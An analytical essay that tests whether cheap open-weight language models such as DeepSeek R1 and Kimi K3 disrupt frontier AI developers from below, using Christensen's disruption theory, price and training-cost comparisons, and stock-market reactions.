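# Whether cheap and specialised AI models are disrupting frontier systems from below

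## Low-end disruption and the AI models it is said to describe

Low-end disruption occurs when a new firm wins an established firm's least demanding buyers with a cheaper and initially worse product, then improves it until mainstream buyers switch too. Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, developed the idea in the 1990s from a study of computer disk drives, and business writers have since applied it to industries including steelmaking and retailing. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model, R1, at a price far below those of its American rivals, and many writers explained its arrival as low-end disruption. Choudhury, Balasubramanian and Xu (2025), in *Why DeepSeek shouldn’t have been a surprise*, argued that disruption theory could have predicted such a challenger, because it describes low-cost alternatives that are less advanced than the best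 products but good enough for many users.

The AI models in question are large language models, programs that take in text and predict what should come next. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the billions of numbers (trillions in the largest models) that the developer adjusts during training. Models read and write in tokens, each about the length of a word or part of one. Developers usually charge per million tokens, at a higher rate for the text the model produces than for the text the customer sends. Companies that build software on a model reach it through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another.

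The incumbents are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They sell frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the best measured capability of their date, and keep the models' parameters private. DeepSeek published R1's parameters, also called weights, which makes R1 an open-weight model that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. Marco Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, notes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) that a developer can publish the weights and still keep the training data and source code private. He adds that when many firms can serve the same model, the cost of renting chips limits what any of them can charge.

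### How an attack from below works

Low-end disruption starts when incumbents, as good companies do, improve their products for their most demanding customers, who are usually also the most profitable. *What Is Disruptive Innovation?* (Christensen, Raynor and McDonald, 2015) describes how these improvements eventually exceed what less demanding customers need, which is known as overshoot. This leaves room at the bottom of the market for an entrant to sell a good-enough product at a lower price. Most of the incumbent's customers won't accept a worse product just because it is cheaper, so they wait until its quality rises before switching.

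MIT Sloan Management Review's *Foundations for Growth* uses American retailing to explain why incumbents give up the bottom of the market. A shop's yearly return on the money tied up in its stock is roughly its gross margin multiplied by the number of times it sells through that stock in a year. Department stores had margins of 40% and sold through their stock three times a year, for a return of 120%. Discount chains such as Wal-Mart and Kmart had margins of only about 23% but sold through their stock more than five times a year, for nearly the same return. A department store that matched the discounters' prices on paint and kitchen utensils, while still selling through its stock three times a year, would have earned about 70%. It could earn 150% by giving the floor space to cosmetics and high fashion, which had margins of 50%. Managers therefore gave up products like paint, which was the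 right decision on the figures they had.

Managers inside companies make similar calculations, often below the level of the chief executive. *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) draws on interviews with disk-drive managers, who favoured projects with high margins and known customers when budgeting, even where senior managers wanted to pursue the new market.

Profit drives both the incumbent's retreat from the low end and the entrant's move upmarket. While incumbents still sell at the low end, several entrants can profit by undercutting their higher prices. Once the incumbents leave, the entrants can undercut only one another, and their margins shrink. Some fail, while others improve their products and move up to where they again face competitors with higher costs. Christensen and colleagues say disruption has occurred when mainstream customers begin to buy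 from the entrant in volume. The incumbent loses market share first and profitability later.

*Why AI is different and what disruptive innovation theory predicts* (Ojomo, 2025) recounts how steel minimills, which use electric arc furnaces, entered the market in the 1960s with low-quality reinforcing bar, a product with margins so thin that the large integrated steelmakers were happy to abandon it. The minimills then moved up to structural beams and later to sheet steel. Electric arc furnaces produced 57% of American raw steel in 2006, up from 45% in 1999, according to the Recycled Materials Association's *Mini-Mills on a Roll*. Christensen and colleagues calculate that the minimill company Nucor took more than 40 years to match the revenue of the largest integrated producers.

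New-market disruption instead begins with people who did not previously buy the product. Xerox sold expensive copiers to large corporations, while school librarians and bowling-league operators made do with carbon paper. In the late 1970s, other firms offered these people personal copiers, then gradually built a major position in the market that Xerox valued. Sustaining innovation, by contrast, makes a product better in the eyes of the incumbent's existing customers. These improvements range from a fifth blade on a razor to major breakthroughs. Christensen and colleagues class Uber mostly as a sustaining innovator, because it launched in a city well supplied with taxis and offered people who already hired rides a service that many of them thought better than a cab.

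Classifying an entrant's innovation as sustaining rather than disruptive reverses the theory's forecast. When an entrant offers a better product to the incumbent's own customers, the incumbent has strong reason to fight and usually beats the entrant or buys it. In Christensen's disk-drive study, only 6% of entrants with sustaining innovations succeeded. If DeepSeek's models are sustaining innovations, the theory that people cite in DeepSeek's favour predicts that it is unlikely to succeed.

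### Five questions to ask of AI

Michael Horn, a co-founder of the Christensen Institute, a research organisation devoted to disruption theory, warned against calling AI disruptive without saying what it disrupts. *What does Disruptive Innovation Theory have to say about AI?* (Horn, 2024) argues that a technology is rarely disruptive in itself, and that disruption depends on the business model around it and the products it competes with. Horn's possible examples included ChatGPT as a threat to tutoring companies. Ojomo, also of the institute, treats AI tools as the entrant and existing ways of working as the incumbent. The claim about DeepSeek is different because DeepSeek and its competitors all sell AI models, so evidence that AI is changing tutoring or office work neither supports nor weakens it.

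To test that claim, it helps to break the theory into parts that can fail separately. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* did this for past cases with four elements. For AI, five questions cover the ground:

1. Did the entrant start below the incumbents in quality, and cheaper?
2. Do buyers already have more performance than they need?
3. Does the entrant improve fast enough to climb?
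4. Do incumbents cede ground instead of fighting for it?
5. Do they lose as a result?

To count as low-end disruption, a product must at first be inferior on the qualities existing customers expect, and a very low price is not enough, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Disruptive Will Innovations from Emerging Markets Be?* Horn's tests for an AI business model include the same condition and also require the new offering to be simpler, more convenient or more affordable. R1 may not meet the first condition. Taboga finds it broadly level with OpenAI's o1, then the leading reasoning model, on published tests of mathematics and science. A product that matches the leader at a fraction of the price looks more like a direct competitor than like reinforcing bar. That judgement depends largely on whether the tests measure what customers pay for, since a model can equal its rivals at mathematics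 and still be less reliable.

MIT Sloan Management Review proposes measuring overshoot by checking, tier by tier, whether customers still pay more for an improved product. If they do, they are not yet overserved, and nobody can disrupt that tier from below. In the late 1990s, investors put hundreds of millions of dollars into online exchanges for steel and other commodities, expecting buyers to want the lowest price, but steel buyers kept paying a premium for distributors who delivered reliably. For AI, the equivalent evidence is whether customers pay more for a better model when one appears. Horn's version of the test is broader because he also accepts products aimed at people who currently use nothing, which would be new-market disruption.

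How fast an entrant moves upmarket depends on how quickly the underlying technology improves. Christensen and colleagues compare Nucor, which took four decades, with the personal-computer maker Compaq, which caught up with the minicomputer leader DEC in 12 years. To disrupt incumbents, the entrant must also stay cheap as it moves upmarket, and Horn specifies that the technology must let it do so without taking on the incumbents' costs. A company that reaches the frontier by spending and charging like a frontier developer has therefore caught up without disrupting anyone in this sense.

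Horn also requires that incumbents see no threat from the new business and no profitable way to serve its customers. This corresponds to the question about ceding ground. In AI, ceding ground would mean that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google leave the cheap end of the market to others and concentrate on their best-paying customers. Cutting prices or offering cheap models of their own would count as fighting. An incumbent might also want to respond but be unable to. MIT Sloan Management Review treats this as a departure from Christensen's theory, which concerns firms that have the means to respond but fail to use them.

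Horn wrote his tests to detect a disruption that might be taking root, so none of them measures whether the incumbents lose. Christensen and colleagues agree that success is not part of the definition, since many firms follow a disruptive path and fail. But the comparison with steelmakers is a claim about outcomes, so it still matters whether the incumbents lose, and the answer may take decades to emerge. Traditional department stores were still in business more than 50 years after the first discount store opened, and R1 is less than two years old. Healthy incumbents in 2026 therefore do little to rule out disruption by 2040, though they are evidence against the claim that it has already happened.

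### Four properties that often travel together

A model can be cheap, small, open or specialised without being any of the other three, though writers on this subject often treat the four as one category.

The disruption argument depends on low prices, but the listed price per token is an imperfect guide because some models use far more tokens than others to reach an answer. The cost per task is what matters to a buyer, and it includes the tokens used, failed attempts and the work of checking the result.

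Whether a model's weights are open affects who may run it. Open weights tend to push prices down, for the reason Taboga gives, but a developer can still charge a high price for running its open-weight model. Incumbents also release open-weight models. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Google's Gemma family can both run on modest hardware.

In the technical sense, a small language model is one that runs on a consumer device, which in 2025 usually meant fewer than 10 billion parameters. R1 has 671 billion. It activates only 37 billion of them at each step, which reduces computation, but the machine must still hold the whole model, so it is too large for an ordinary laptop.

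A model has narrow scope if a developer has trained or tuned it to do one kind of task well. Tuning is further training on a chosen set of examples, and open weights make it easier because outsiders can do it on their own machines. A specialised model can be any size.

The table sorts five models or types of model by these properties. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model Kimi K3 in July 2026.

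| Model | Price relative to the frontier | Weights | Size | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Far below | Open | Large (671 billion parameters) | General |
| Kimi K3 | Near | Open | Very large (2.8 trillion parameters) | General |
| A model under 10 billion parameters | Usually far below | Open or closed | Small | General or narrow |
| A coding model tuned from open weights | Usually below, depending on the model underneath | Open or closed | Same as the model underneath | Narrow |
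| A frontier developer's own small model | Below that developer's best model | Open or closed | Smaller than the best model; exact figure often unpublished | Usually general |

R1 and Kimi K3, the two releases that alarmed investors most, are neither small nor specialised, so they are not evidence that such models are winning. Kimi K3 is not especially cheap either. Taboga concludes that it was a near-frontier model with a near-frontier price.

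The last row poses a different problem. Anthropic sells models ranging from Fable down to Haiku, and OpenAI sells models from Sol down to Luna. A customer who moves from Anthropic's best model to Haiku has decided that a cheaper model is good enough, which is a sign of overshoot, but Anthropic keeps the customer. Figures that show cheap models gaining ground are therefore weak evidence of disruption unless they also show which companies sell those models.

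Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. It gives an entrant a less expensive way to improve its models, but it also makes the entrant dependent on a leader whose work it can copy. An agent is a system in which a model pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Besides the model, Taboga lists other things a working service needs, including software that calls the model repeatedly and handles its failures, search systems that supply current information, and computers that deliver answers at a tolerable speed.

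A product can be narrower or broader in scope than the models it uses. A company can use a general model only for insurance claims, and a general agent can hand parts of its job to specialised models. Some forecasters expect customers to buy AI mainly as many separate services, each with a bounded task, rather than as one agent with broad goals. Cheaper models would make both kinds of product cheaper to build, so a fall in price would not by itself favour either.

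## The case that cheap open-weight models undercut the frontier

In December 2024 DeepSeek, a company that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, published a general-purpose model called V3. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which is V3 with further training in working through a problem before answering it. OpenAI had introduced this kind of reasoning model four months earlier with a preview of o1. *DeepSeek-R1 Release* (DeepSeek, 2025) claimed that R1 performed on par with o1. DeepSeek released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model, and it allowed customers to train other models on R1's answers. It also published six smaller models distilled from R1.

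The extra training was a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and a scoring system rewards the good ones. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains, the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program checked them, for instance by comparing the final number with the correct one. Each answer's reward depended on how it compared with the other 15:

advantage = (answer's score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

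If four of the 16 answers are right and earn one point each, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the right ones more likely. DeepSeek chose this method partly because it needs less computing than the usual one. It also needs no worked solutions written by people. An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned to reason through this method alone, and its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained the released R1 in several stages, which included training on about 800,000 example answers.

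### What R1 cost to use

The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens at the time of R1's release. The o1 prices come from VentureBeat's *Open-source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1*, and the others from Taboga.

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | $0.55 | $2.19 |
| OpenAI o1 | $15.00 | $60.00 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | $2.50 | $10.00 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $3.00 | $15.00 |

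R1 cost about one twenty-seventh as much per token as o1. Its output price was about a seventh of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but Sonnet answered without reasoning at length, so a customer who switched to R1 would have paid for many more tokens per answer.

R1 was far cheaper than OpenAI's reasoning model, but it was not the cheapest on sale. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking came out a month before R1, cost considerably less and beat it on the only three benchmarks that Google reported.

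Part of R1's low price came from engineering. Patel and colleagues credit a technique that cuts the memory a model needs to keep track of a conversation by about 93%. They also think DeepSeek sold R1 at cost to win customers. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* attributes most of the price gap with o1 to OpenAI's large markup. This matters for the comparison with minimills, which had a cheaper way of making steel. OpenAI could remove a markup by cutting its price, but it would need new methods to match a competitor's lower costs.

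### What R1 cost to train

The training costs drew even more attention than the prices and alarmed investors in chipmakers. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts V3's training at 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Almost all of that went on the first stage, in which V3 processed 14.8 trillion tokens of text.

DeepSeek did not give a figure for R1's additional training until September 2025. It had used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours to make R1-Zero and about 80 hours to make R1, plus 5,000 chip-hours to prepare examples. At the same rental rate, this comes to about $294,000. R1 could not exist without V3, and the combined figure for both is about $5.9 million, but CTV News's *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* presented the smaller figure as the price of the whole model.

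Even that total covers only the computing for the final training runs. The V3 report says it excludes earlier research and trial experiments, and it also omits salaries. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on another open model, explains why such figures mislead. Its developers calculated that training their model would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour, but preferred to report how long the work took. They had to test several settings at each stage, evaluate the results and wait out unstable machines, and the sum also left out any new research ideas.

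Patel and colleagues said the $6 million headline figure was wrong, and compared it to mistaking the cost of one part for the cost of the whole product. They estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history, and put the total cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion. These are outside estimates, and DeepSeek shared the chips with the hedge fund, which used them for trading.

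Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a DeepSeek competitor, accepted the $6 million figure but rejected what people compared it with. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, not billions. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of quality fell about fourfold a year. He also judged V3 somewhat worse than the American models of a year earlier, so he would have expected it to cost about an eighth as much. By his account, DeepSeek was at best on the industry's usual trend.

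Epoch AI, a research institute, defended the reported figure by working it out independently. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so a model with 37 billion active parameters trained on 14.8 trillion tokens needs about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips could have done this in the reported 55 days at only 23% of their theoretical speed, so the cost was, if anything, high for such a model. Epoch AI also estimated that R1's additional training cost about $1 million, more than DeepSeek later disclosed.

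The dispute is mostly about what the number measures, and there is little sign that DeepSeek falsified it. V3's final training run was probably several times cheaper than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. But an entrant that hopes to move upmarket must keep training new models and pay for failed experiments, so its total spending matters more than the cost of one run. If Patel and colleagues are roughly right about the servers, DeepSeek has spent much more than the headlines suggested.

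### The disruption reading

Howard Yu, who learned the theory in Christensen's doctoral seminar, gave one of the fullest versions of the argument in IMD's *How a 30-Year-Old Chart Explains Intel's Fall, Nvidia's Rise, and DeepSeek's Disruption* (2025). He started from Christensen's idea of asymmetric motivation, in which an entrant wants the bottom of the market more than the incumbent wants to keep it. His main precedent was Intel, which stayed with fast, power-hungry processors while chips built on ARM's simpler designs took more than 90% of the smartphone market. Yu saw the same habit in Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre venture that OpenAI had just announced with Oracle and SoftBank. He argued that developers in Asia, Africa and Latin America could not afford the best models and would take one "90% as good" at half the cost. American export controls had limited DeepSeek to weaker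 chips, which pushed it to find cheaper methods.

Yu lists both OpenAI and Nvidia as threatened incumbents. The claim about Nvidia is separate, because DeepSeek could take OpenAI's customers while those customers' requests still ran on Nvidia's chips.

Philippe Silberzahn (2025), in *Disruptive innovation*, focuses on why incumbents would struggle to respond even after seeing the threat. Traditional airlines understood how low-cost carriers worked, but the assets they already owned made copying them unattractive. He argues that a company that has bet on very large models is in a similar position. He also expected low prices to enlarge the market, so that AI would need less computing per task but probably more in total. His technical details are unreliable. For example, he says that DeepSeek trained on chips from game consoles, but the H800s it used are data-centre chips. He also describes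 R1 as equal to the very best models, which is hard to reconcile with calling it disruptive.

In Harvard Business Review, Choudhury and colleagues place DeepSeek in a wider group of Chinese developers. They argue that many of these developers save money with cheaper hardware and an open architecture, and that many adapt their models to particular fields. R1 fits the first description but not the second. They also describe the benefits of using several models, and a mixed arrangement in which a company combines outside suppliers with its own developers. If most companies did this, frontier developers would keep these customers but lose part of their spending.

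The three accounts overlap enough to combine into one argument:

1. Frontier developers build mainly for their most demanding buyers, who pay the most.
2. Most of the work that buyers give to AI models needs less than the best model can do.
3. Open-weight developers can supply a model good enough for that work at a much lower price.
4. Their models improve faster than the needs of ordinary buyers grow.
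5. Frontier developers cannot match the price without giving up the income that pays for their next model, so they retreat towards the top of the market.
6. Therefore cheap models will take the bulk of the market, starting with the simplest work, and frontier developers will be left with too few buyers to support their spending.

R1's release gave the third premise its best support. The Strategist's *Will DeepSeek upend US tech dominance?* partly supports the first and fifth. It argues that the leading American companies must have known cheaper models were possible, because research on running models with less computing had been public since 2022, and that they apparently chose not to pursue them. Google's cheap reasoning model fits poorly with that view.

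The second and fourth premises are about buyers, and a low price does not establish either. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025) reports one relevant test, in which models had to analyse and visualise scientific data. R1 was not the most accurate, but it was among the best at balancing ability against cost. Buyers therefore faced a trade-off, though the test could not show how many would give up accuracy to save money.

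### Why the cheap model need not catch up

Amodei responded to the excitement by saying that DeepSeek had come close only to American models that were seven to ten months older. Yu quotes him and answers that disruption may require only a good-enough product. This leads to the strongest form of the argument, that a cheap model only has to be good enough for most buyers and never has to equal the best one.

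Suppose a company wants a model to sort its customers' emails, and a frontier model first does this reliably in January. If cheap models always stay nine months behind, one of them will do the job reliably by October. Two years later the frontier is still nine months ahead, but this company has no use for the lead. The same holds for every fixed task. A constant gap therefore only delays the loss of each buyer, and evidence that cheap models are still behind does not refute the argument. Tunguz (2025), in *DeepSeek shows AI startups can now outpace the tech giants*, asked why a buyer would pay so much if the cheap model works as well. Tunguz, a venture investor, expected the main winners to be startups that build products on top of the models.

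The argument's weak point is its assumption that the task stays fixed. A company that has automated its email may next want a model to handle refunds, then whole complaints, and each time only the newest models may be good enough. Cheap models would then always be nine months behind the company's needs. Even with fixed tasks, a frontier developer has nine months to sell each new ability without cheap competition. If it earns enough in that time to pay for the next model, it can keep losing older work to cheaper rivals indefinitely.

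### The argument in 2026

By July 2026, companies that bought, hosted and sold Chinese open-weight models were making this argument. NPR interviewed several for *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*. Eugene Cheah, the head of Featherless, which hosts about 30,000 models, said that many groups working with open models were content with "N-1", meaning a model one step behind the frontier. He compared the choice to one between a Ferrari and a Honda. Flo Crivello, whose company Lindy had moved its AI assistants from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek-V4, called the switch a simple business decision because DeepSeek-V4 was ten times cheaper.

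Victor Su-Ortiz of MiniMax, a Shanghai AI developer, accepted that the most advanced models might do better at research and difficult reasoning, but argued that customers should send repetitive, high-volume coding work to MiniMax's model at a tenth of the cost.

All three have a commercial interest, because Featherless and MiniMax make money from cheap models and Crivello was defending a decision he had already made. Still, their version of the argument fits Christensen's definition of disruption better than the original did. Admirers of R1 often said it was as good as the leading model, while Cheah and Su-Ortiz concede that their models are worse at some things and say that many buyers do not care. Cheah adds that the gap is shrinking, but his argument does not depend on it.

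NPR also found people who disagreed. Jon Gordner, who runs the software startup Comment.io, said a cheaper model was not worth it if his company then had to spend two or three weeks fixing its mistakes. This directly contradicts the second premise, at least for his kind of work. He added that Anthropic and OpenAI were selling subscriptions at a deep discount, and that he would look at Chinese models once the discounts ended. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the business-spending company Ramp, doubted the fifth premise. He expected American developers to compete by holding down their prices or releasing good open models of their own.

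Kimi K3's near-frontier price is another problem for the argument. Moonshot AI charged $15 per million output tokens, nearly seven times what DeepSeek had charged for R1, though well below the $50 that Anthropic charged for Fable 5. If other open-weight developers also raise their prices as their models improve, the third premise fails.

### What the argument predicts

If cheap models are disrupting the frontier from below, the predictions in this table should hold. The last column gives the results that would count against each one.

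| Group | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | Most stop paying extra when a better model appears | Buyers move quickly to new frontier models, even at higher prices |
| Buyers | They move simple work to cheap models first and harder work later | Cheap models remain confined to simple work |
| Entrants | Their models handle more kinds of work each year while staying far cheaper per finished task | Their prices or costs per task approach those of the frontier |
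| Entrants | They can pay for each new model without spending like a frontier developer | They need frontier-sized budgets, or stop releasing strong models |
| Incumbents | They leave the cheap end of the market and concentrate on their best-paying customers | They cut prices and offer small or open models of their own |
| Incumbents | They lose share of spending first, and profitability later | Their revenue keeps pace with the market and their margins hold |

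Growth in the use of cheap models is not on the list, because it would also occur if those models only took work that frontier developers no longer profited from, or work that nobody would have paid frontier prices for. Token counts are especially easy to misread. If cheap models processed half of all tokens at a tenth of the frontier price, they would account for only about 9% of revenue.

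## The case that cheap models follow the frontier without displacing it

Cheap models could do much of the world's AI work and still leave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with most of the profits. Some people who expect this say that R1 was never a case of disruption from below, others that its low cost was part of a trend that benefits every developer, and others that a model is only one part of what customers pay for.

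### Whether R1 entered from below

R1 matched o1 on several benchmarks at release. If those benchmarks are a fair guide to its ability, R1 was a sustaining innovation with a low price, and the history of steel minimills is little help in predicting what happens next.

The best-known precedent for this objection is Uber, which Christensen and colleagues concluded in 2015 was not disruptive. Groden (2015), in *Why Uber isn’t Disruptive but Netflix Is*, describes how they contrasted it with Netflix, which they considered disruptive. Netflix's early service did not suit most customers of the video-rental chain Blockbuster, who wanted a film immediately, but it improved and drew away enough of them to bankrupt Blockbuster in 2010.

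R1 is harder to classify than Uber because its price suggests a low-end entry, while its test scores suggest the opposite. Amodei said Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much better at real-world coding than V3, the model on which R1 was built, and also praised Claude's manner with users. If he was right, DeepSeek started below its rivals on some qualities that customers paid for. As an Anthropic executive, he has a strong interest in praising Claude, but his claim also makes DeepSeek look more like a disruptor.

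The management researchers Schmidt and Druehl classify innovations by which buyers switch first (summarised in Anderson 2008). High-end encroachment starts with buyers who will pay a premium for more capability, as with a new Pentium chip. Low-end encroachment starts with buyers who want a lower price or have simpler needs. It can begin in a separate market, as mobile phones did before they replaced landlines, or take the incumbent's customers immediately, as discount stores did.

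Under this scheme, R1 could match o1 at mathematics and still count as an immediate low-end encroachment if its first customers were mostly people who found o1 too expensive. Kimi K3 looks more like an ordinary competitor, since its quality and price were both near the frontier.

Cheap models may also disrupt some incumbents but not others. Christensen and colleagues treat disruption as relative to a firm's existing business. The internet was a sustaining innovation for mail-order retailers, who could use it to make more money in the way they already did, but it was disruptive to shops that could not use it to lower their costs. Similarly, a cloud company can profit from renting out computers to run R1, while a company that charges for access to its own model may lose sales.

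The main reply to the classification argument is that a rival can ruin a firm without fitting the definition of disruption. Uber is also an awkward case for that argument. The economist Joshua Gans, in Digitopoly's *Is Uber disruptive?* (2015), points out that Christensen and his co-authors had to call Uber an outlier. They attributed much of its success to regulation, which controlled entry and prices and left taxi companies with little practice at innovating. Gans classed Uber as disruptive because many people at first thought its drivers less safe and it attracted young people who found taxis expensive.

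Other entrants have overturned markets from the expensive end. strategy+business calls such cases "top-down disruptions" and gives the example of Federal Express. In the early 1970s the United States Postal Service and UPS dominated package delivery, but neither catered well to businesses that needed documents very quickly.

The classification argument therefore removes one reason to expect OpenAI to lose, but it doesn't show that OpenAI is safe. OpenAI still faces a price war with sellers of similar products, and the result depends on how well incumbents can compete. Frontier developers have far more freedom than regulated taxi companies had, because they can change their prices and release new models when they choose.

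### Costs that were falling anyway

Amodei published his essay on 29 January 2025, nine days after R1's release. He ran one of DeepSeek's competitors and was defending American controls on chip exports to China, which would make it harder for DeepSeek to compete. His claim that V3's training cost was at best on trend depends on an account of how the industry's costs fall.

Researchers keep finding better model designs and more efficient ways to use their chips. Amodei calls the gain from each discovery a compute multiplier. With a multiplier of two, a developer can spend $5 million to reach a test score that used to cost $10 million. Most multipliers are about 1.2, a few are about 2, and occasionally one is about 10. In a 2020 paper, his team estimated the combined gain from better algorithms at 1.68 times a year. He now guesses fourfold a year, which allows for faster research since then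 and for better hardware.

Developers then spend the savings on stronger models, because customers value the extra ability highly. The cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls while training budgets rise. On this account, American developers can adopt DeepSeek's efficient methods and train a better model for the money they had already planned to spend, whereas an integrated steelmaker could not copy the minimills' advantage so easily.

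Amodei attributed R1 to timing. Training models to reason was new and developers were still spending little on it, so raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. For a while, any company with a strong base model could make a good reasoning model. He expected this to end quickly as spending rose to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. But Taboga reports that Kimi K3 ranked third on a broad index of model ability eighteen months later, so at least one challenger had kept up. Its price, which is close to that of frontier models, fits Amodei's view better.

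He also doubted that DeepSeek was a low-cost company. He cited reports, which he could not confirm, that it had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, and guessed that the major American developers had two to three times as many. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost $1.6 billion to buy and another $944 million to operate.

Obsolete's *DeepSeek Made it Even Harder for US AI Companies to Ever Reach Profitability* used his argument against him. If DeepSeek's costs were on trend, American developers had presumably made similar savings, yet they still charged much more. Their prices must have included a substantial profit margin, and DeepSeek had now undercut those prices. They would have to charge less without a matching fall in costs. Obsolete took OpenAI's swift release of a small reasoning model, at roughly double DeepSeek's price, as a sign that OpenAI had seen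 the threat.

A rough calculation supports this reply. If costs fall fourfold a year, they fall by a factor of about 1.6 in four months, the time between the preview of o1 and DeepSeek's release of R1. R1's price per token was about 27 times lower than o1's. Amodei's trend may explain what V3 cost to train, but it cannot explain most of that price gap. The rest has to come from differences between the models, OpenAI's markup or DeepSeek's readiness to sell at cost. Obsolete had no access to either company's accounts, though, and a high margin on each answer doesn't make a company profitable, because it must also pay for research and the next model.

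Amodei's argument is thus a good answer to the claim that DeepSeek had found a lasting cost advantage, but it does little to address the threat of a price war. He told ChinaTalk that several companies would soon produce models of V3's quality very cheaply. That would leave little profit in selling such models, so a frontier developer would have to keep offering something better.

### What customers buy besides the weights

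Taboga argues that customers buy a service, and that a model's weights are only one of its inputs. Another is the software that runs the model, which he calls a harness. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and edit programs, are harnesses sold as products. The model also needs tools, such as databases, and it needs search because its training data doesn't include today's prices or a newly amended regulation. The provider needs enough computers to serve its customers, many of whom also want a contract that covers reliability, security and data handling.

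Publishing a model's weights does not provide the computers to serve it or the accountability that some customers need. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot AI had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked the computers to meet demand. Banks, hospitals and public bodies often need a supplier they can hold liable, and Chinese laws that require companies to cooperate with state intelligence make a Chinese supplier harder for them to accept.

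Switching also takes work, because a company that has connected a coding agent to its own systems and set its permissions would have to redo much of this. Taboga sees the premium that buyers paid for closed models in 2025 as a sign that switching is hard, but he notes that closed models' share of traffic on one marketplace has since fallen sharply.

Incumbents can also train on their records of how people use their models, including the corrections users make. How long this advantage lasts depends partly on whether rivals can copy the results through distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The accusation remains contested, and Moonshot AI has neither confirmed nor denied that such data went into Kimi K3.

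Taboga gives a mathematical reason why copying may work poorly for agents. The copy learns from situations that the original model reached. Once it makes a mistake of its own, it may face a situation for which it has no example. If it departs from the original's path with probability ε at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of at least one departure over T steps is:

1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ

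With a 1% chance per step, this comes to about 10% over 10 steps and 63% over 100. Unlike a pure copy, a model trained by reinforcement learning has practised recovering from its own errors. But a developer can distil a model and then train it with reinforcement learning, so the formula describes the weakest form of copying. Taboga himself considers it an open question whether the incumbents' data will keep its value.

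### The open-source software precedent

Taboga draws a historical comparison with open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. When it spread in the 1990s, established vendors feared that free substitutes would destroy their profits. Three decades later, both open-source and proprietary software remain profitable.

He explains this partly by who the users were. Free software suited organisations with their own engineers, who wanted to inspect the code or run it at scale without paying for each user. Many others preferred to buy a finished system with support. Vendors also moved into related services, such as security, managed databases and consulting. Free web-server software helped create the commercial internet, which increased demand for paid databases and cloud computing. Some incumbents profited from the free software itself. Microsoft, once hostile to the Linux operating system,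 now supports it on its cloud service.

He qualifies the comparison in two ways. First, today's open-weight models come from companies rather than volunteers. These companies pay for expensive training runs and publish the results for strategic reasons, so they could stop. Second, although the software industry as a whole kept its profits, firms whose main product had a free substitute lost some of theirs.

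The second qualification is also the best reply to his argument. If free weights move profits from one kind of company to another, the losers could include OpenAI and Anthropic. Google can fall back on its search engine, its cloud business and an enormous base of users. OpenAI and Anthropic have fewer other businesses, though they get some protection from selling chat subscriptions and coding agents as well as access to their models.

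The other parts of the service don't have to come from a frontier developer either. An American cloud company can run a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers, keep customers' data away from the model's developer, and sign the contract itself. Taboga accepts that open weights can run on trusted domestic machines. He also warns that developers who depend too heavily on selling access to models may see their margins shrink before they have built other businesses. Even those businesses may not stay protected. For example, strong competition from Chinese chipmakers could make the computing needed to serve a model much cheaper.

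His conclusion is therefore compatible with serious harm to some incumbents. He adds that open models already match closed ones on several valuable tasks at a small fraction of the cost. He also cannot rule out that a future open model will overtake the frontier while staying cheap.

### Reactions in stock and bond markets

Taboga compares share prices around the two releases to see which companies investors thought would lose. The table gives some of his figures, which measure the change in closing price from the first to the last day of each period. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares, so he uses futures on their expected value, traded on cryptocurrency exchanges.

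| Company or index | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| SOX index of semiconductor companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| OpenAI (futures) | Not available | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | Not available | −1.8% |
| Zhipu AI | Not available | −35.1% |
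| MiniMax | Not available | −17.1% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |

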